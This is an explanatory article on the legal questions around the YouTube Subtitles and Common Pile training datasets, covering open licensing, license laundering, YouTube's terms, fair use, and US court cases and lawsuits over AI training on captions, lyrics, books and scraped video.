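EleutherAI took a different approach with the Common Pile, an 8-terabyte text collection it released with other research groups in June 2025. Kandpal and colleagues limited the collection to public domain and openly licensed works. Open licences let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. YouTube offers uploaders one such licence, Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY), which requires people who reuse a work to credit its creator.

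Researchers built the *Creative Commons YouTube* dataset by picking more than 2,000 channels by hand and transcribing over 1.1 million of their CC BY videos, about 470,000 hours in all. They used the speech-recognition model Whisper, so they did not need to copy captions that a creator might have paid for. The dataset card lists 998,104 transcripts after filtering, with 18.6 GB of text, more than four times as much as EleutherAI reported for YouTube Subtitles.

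Kandpal and colleagues chose the channels by hand because of "license laundering", which happens when someone republishes a copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant. For example, a YouTube user could upload another person's lecture and mark it CC BY. A program that collected every video with that label would include the lecture without the lecturer's consent. The dataset card calls the problem "rampant" on YouTube. The researchers left out YouTube Commons, an existing collection of transcripts, because they were not confident that the copyright holders had granted its licences. They accept that some mislabelled videos may remain in their own dataset.

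A licence on a whole dataset can be misleading too. Salesforce told Quartz that the Pile had come with "a permissive license". But Kandpal and colleagues explain that the licence on a collection may not match the rights in the documents inside it. EleutherAI could license its own work in compiling the Pile, but it could not give permission on behalf of Thorn or Brownlee.

To test whether openly licensed text was good enough, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile. The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. Those Llama models are small and date from 2023, so the result does not show that a company could build a leading model of 2026 this way.

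Choosing an open licence may not mean agreeing to AI training. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that a person who chose one may never have considered language models, although most such licences cover media and formats that did not exist at the time. A teacher who released a lecture under CC BY years ago may have been thinking of other teachers. The licence's credit requirement is also hard to meet. Developers can name the creator when they share the transcript, but researchers are still working out how to trace a model's answer to the texts that influenced it. A creator who asked only for credit may therefore get none when a chatbot draws on their video.

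## Whether the collection and training were lawful

Some creators called the use of their captions theft. Under US law, their complaint raises three separate questions, and different people have the right to sue over each.

| Question | Who could sue | Whom they could sue |
|---|---|---|
| Did the collector break YouTube's terms? | YouTube | Black or EleutherAI |
| Did copying or training infringe copyright? | The owners of the captions | EleutherAI and the companies that used the Pile |
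| Did anyone bypass a technical protection? | Anyone the bypassing harmed | Whoever did the bypassing |

There is no reported court decision on any of these questions for YouTube Subtitles, but judges have ruled on similar disputes. Plaintiffs in at least two lawsuits against Anthropic name the dataset.

### YouTube's terms

Black's script broke YouTube's rule against access by "automated means", as Gao and colleagues acknowledged in their table of consent. US courts usually ask whether a user had fair notice of a website's terms, but EleutherAI could hardly claim it lacked notice, since its own paper discusses those terms.

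YouTube's terms of service are a contract between YouTube and its users, so YouTube is the obvious plaintiff if someone breaches them. A creator who sued would have to show that the contract gives creators a right to enforce it, which would be difficult. YouTube does not appear to have sued EleutherAI. It may now be too late to do so, because California generally allows four years to sue over a written contract and Black collected the captions in 2020.

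YouTube doesn't seem to have tried very hard to stop the code either. Depoix remarked that YouTube could have blocked it but had not, and Google mentioned neither the code nor the dataset when it replied to Proof News about its action against scraping. Depoix's remark matters for the question about technical protections, though a website does not give a program permission by failing to block it.

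According to Fortune (2024), The New York Times reported that Google knew OpenAI was taking YouTube content but did not denounce it publicly for fear of drawing attention to its own use of the videos. Nobody has reported that Google made a similar decision about the Pile.

Under contract law, Anthropic is probably right that YouTube's terms cover only direct use of the platform. A contract usually binds only the parties that agreed to it, and Anthropic got these captions from the Pile. A company can also be liable for persuading someone else to break a contract, but Anthropic was founded in 2021, after Black had finished collecting the captions.

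The argument is not a defense to a copyright claim. A company can infringe copyright by copying a text it got from somebody else, even if it never agreed to the terms of the site where the text first appeared.

### Who owns the captions

The copyright in a caption usually belongs to whoever wrote the words it records. For a scripted show like Crash Course, that is probably the production company. Under YouTube's terms, creators keep ownership of their videos and give YouTube a licence to use them. A word-for-word transcript adds little that copyright protects, so the transcription service Brownlee pays probably has no copyright in the captions.

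Translations are more complicated because a translator makes creative choices and can own the copyright in the result. Until September 2020, YouTube let viewers contribute captions to other people's videos, so some of the translated text in the dataset may belong partly to volunteers. The lyrics in a captioned music video usually belong to a music publisher rather than the channel.

The owner of an American work must register it with the US Copyright Office before suing, and generally must have registered it before the infringement to claim the fixed damages that make a lawsuit worthwhile. Music publishers routinely register their works, but YouTubers who post several videos a week probably rarely do. That may help explain why the copyright claims that mention the captions have come from publishers.

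Copyright owners have three years to sue, and many courts count from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it. A creator who learned about the dataset from Proof News in July 2024 might therefore have until July 2027.

### The Pile paper's fair-use argument

Fair use is the US rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work was used, and the effect on the market for the work.

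Gao and colleagues observed that machine learning researchers had paid little attention to whether processing and distributing other people's data might break copyright law. They gave three reasons for thinking the Pile was legal, but said they were not offering legal advice.

Their first reason was that EleutherAI's use was non-commercial. They called such use "preemptively fair use", citing the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that people could record television programmes at home. This overstates the law, because a non-commercial purpose helps a fair use defence but doesn't guarantee that it succeeds. In 2024 an appeals court accepted that the Internet Archive's free lending of scanned books was non-commercial but still ruled that it was not fair use.

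They also argued that the use was transformative, meaning that it gave the material a new purpose. They said the documents had to be processed before they were useful for training, and that the processed text was useless for the documents' original purposes. Finally, they argued that they needed the full text because a model has to learn how words relate across long passages.

The non-commercial argument is of little use to most of the companies. Anthropic sells access to Claude, and Databricks licensed Dolly for commercial use. Salesforce and Apple have a better case because both described their models as research, but they are still businesses.

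The argument about transformation may be stronger for the companies than for EleutherAI, because a company that trains a model uses the captions to produce something very different, while EleutherAI distributed copies that anyone could read. The argument for taking the full text applies to anyone who trains a language model.

The paper's legal section doesn't discuss the effect on the market, which courts have recently given a lot of weight. For captions, a judge would have to consider whether the models take viewers or income from the channels, and whether creators could have sold licences for this use.

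As a precaution, Gao and colleagues published code that let users rebuild the Pile without chosen components. They admitted that they lacked the information to tell which individual texts were under copyright.

### What US courts have decided

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether companies could train language models on copyrighted books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup decided that the training was fair use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that he considered separately the pirated books Anthropic had stored in a central library. Dataconomy summarises the result as allowing training while piracy remains illegal.

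*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case and that the settlement was approved in July 2026. It calls the sum a benchmark for developers "training on unlicensed material". That is misleading, because Anthropic had already won on training and the settlement was over the pirated copies.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but mainly because the thirteen authors who sued had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing work. Neither ruling binds other judges.

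The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a legal research company, had trained a system on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' victory (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the court found that copyright protected 2,243 headnotes and that Ross's use of them to build a competitor to Westlaw was not fair use.

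Lawyers disagree about how far this decision reaches. The court stressed that Ross was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks the decision should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Mills reads it more broadly, as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging.

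Even on that reading, the decision would not fit the subtitles well. Ross competed directly with Westlaw, while CodeGen and BloombergGPT do not compete with YouTube channels. There was also little sign of a market for caption licences in 2020, and YouTube added its permission setting only in December 2024. A creator would have a stronger argument against a company that used the captions today.

*Bartz* suggests that a company can win on training and still lose over how it got the text. Captions fall somewhere between the books Anthropic bought and those it took from pirate libraries. The creators had put them online for anyone to see, but neither they nor YouTube had authorised EleutherAI's copy. A company could argue that it downloaded that copy only to train a model, and that fair use covers both steps. Books3 is a bigger problem for companies that downloaded the complete Pile, because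 its pirated books closely resemble those in *Bartz*.

In May 2025 the Copyright Office also concluded that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) describes the question as still unsettled in early November 2026.

### Lawsuits that name YouTube Subtitles

The dataset has come up in court because captions on music videos often contain song lyrics. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO first sued Anthropic in October 2023. Their original complaint cited Common Crawl as an example of where Anthropic had found their lyrics.

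That case now covers 499 songs, and both sides have asked Judge Eumi Lee to decide it without a trial. The publishers say neither the training nor Claude's output of lyrics is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic says the training is fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

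At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence of training, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another hearing nine days later, the latest reported step in the case, she called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

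The publishers' second suit does name YouTube Subtitles. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed on 28 January, alleges that some of the searches used to build the dataset were aimed at official music videos and lyric videos. None of the 12 search terms that Proof News quoted is about music, but it did not quote the other 483. The complaint also alleges, without giving a source, that Anthropic "continues to employ The Pile" for its newest models.

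The publishers' evidence for Anthropic's earlier use of the Pile is the company's 2021 research paper and an Ars Technica article on the Proof News findings, so their complaint adds little to what the investigation had already established. On 4 November 2026 a judge dismissed the publishers' claims, which covered more than 20,000 songs, but allowed them to amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

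The music company BMG sued Anthropic on 17 March 2026. Its *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) says that YouTube Subtitles contains the lyrics of "7 Rings" and "Rain On Me", and cites both the Proof News article and its search tool. BMG alleges "upon information and belief" that Anthropic used the Pile, a phrase lawyers use when they believe something but can't yet prove it.

BMG also accuses Anthropic of stripping song titles, songwriter credits and copyright notices from the lyrics. A similar accusation would be hard to make about the subtitles, because the dataset had no video titles or channel names for Anthropic to remove.

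BMG's suit covers 493 compositions, according to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026), which reported a much broader suit by Sony and Warner that August. No ruling on BMG's claims has been reported. If BMG won, the owner of the lyrics would get the money, and the person who captioned the video would probably get nothing.

### Suits over Books3 and the Pile

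Authors have sued several of the companies in the investigation over the use of their books to train AI. Proof News reported that by July 2024, Bloomberg had argued fair use in one such case and plaintiffs had voluntarily dropped a case against EleutherAI. Authors have since sued Apple and Salesforce.

In the case closest to the subtitles, three authors sued Nvidia in March 2024, alleging that it knowingly trained NeMo Megatron and other models on the Pile, according to their law firm, Susman Godfrey. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reported that on 5 May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar let most of the case proceed, including claims about models the authors could not identify. He dismissed one claim, that Nvidia was liable because it could control and profited from infringement by others, but let the authors revise it, according to Loeb & Loeb's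 *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026).

Tigar decided only that the allegations were plausible. But if Nvidia has to hand over its training records in the case, they could show whether it used all 22 components of the Pile. Those records would be much better evidence about the subtitles than the single sentence on Nvidia's model card.

Similar evidence about Anthropic has already come out, but only for books. BMG's complaint, drawing on *Bartz*, says that an Anthropic co-founder downloaded at least 196,640 books from Books3 in early 2021. The download doesn't show that Anthropic had the subtitles, since people also shared Books3 separately from the Pile.

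### YouTubers' suits over video

YouTubers have also sued, but over video files and under a different part of the law. In November 2025, two golf channels and the company behind h3h3 Productions sued Nvidia, according to Law360's *Nvidia Faces More Allegations Of YouTube AI Scraping* (2025). They rely on documents that the news site 404 Media published in August 2024, the month after the Proof News investigation, about the data for Nvidia's Cosmos video model. 404 Media reported that another YouTuber, David Millette, also sued Nvidia in August 2024, for unjust enrichment and unfair competition.

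The 2025 suit accuses Nvidia of bypassing YouTube's protections for its video files. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It does not generally ban bypassing one that only prevents copying, although it restricts the sale of tools for doing so.

Nvidia relies on that distinction, according to *Nvidia Says YouTubers' AI Scraping Suit Undermines Fair Use* (Kim, 2026). MLex's *Nvidia pushes to dismiss amended US DMCA claims over YouTube scraping* (2026) reports that Nvidia also argues the protections do not control access, because anyone with an internet connection can watch the videos. NVIDIA's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss* (2026) listed a hearing before Judge Edward Davila for 28 May 2026, and Nvidia was still seeking dismissal on 26 May.

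Other judges have let similar suits go ahead:

- **Snap:** the company must face claims that it scraped YouTube videos to train video generators, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026).
- **ByteDance:** on 2 October 2026 a judge found it plausible that TikTok's owner had bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.
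- **Apple:** the company argued that creators had sued under the wrong part of the DMCA, as Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA* reported. Judge Richard Seeborg let the case continue on 9 October, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026).
- **Runway:** a New York judge refused to dismiss a case against the video-generation company, Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports.

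At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The creators still have to prove the allegations. Amazon, facing a similar suit over its Nova Reel model, called the claims "entirely speculative" because the creators had not linked it to certain datasets, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*.

The YouTube Subtitles dataset is well documented, but creators would have little evidence that anyone bypassed a protection to make it. Depoix's code requested captions as a browser does, and by his account YouTube had not tried to block it. Breaking a written rule probably doesn't count as bypassing a protection. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* explains that in December 2025 a New York judge held that ignoring robots.txt, a file listing pages that automated programs should avoid, did not violate the DMCA's ban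 on bypassing protections. The companies that downloaded the Pile have an even simpler defence, since they could get the captions without going through YouTube.
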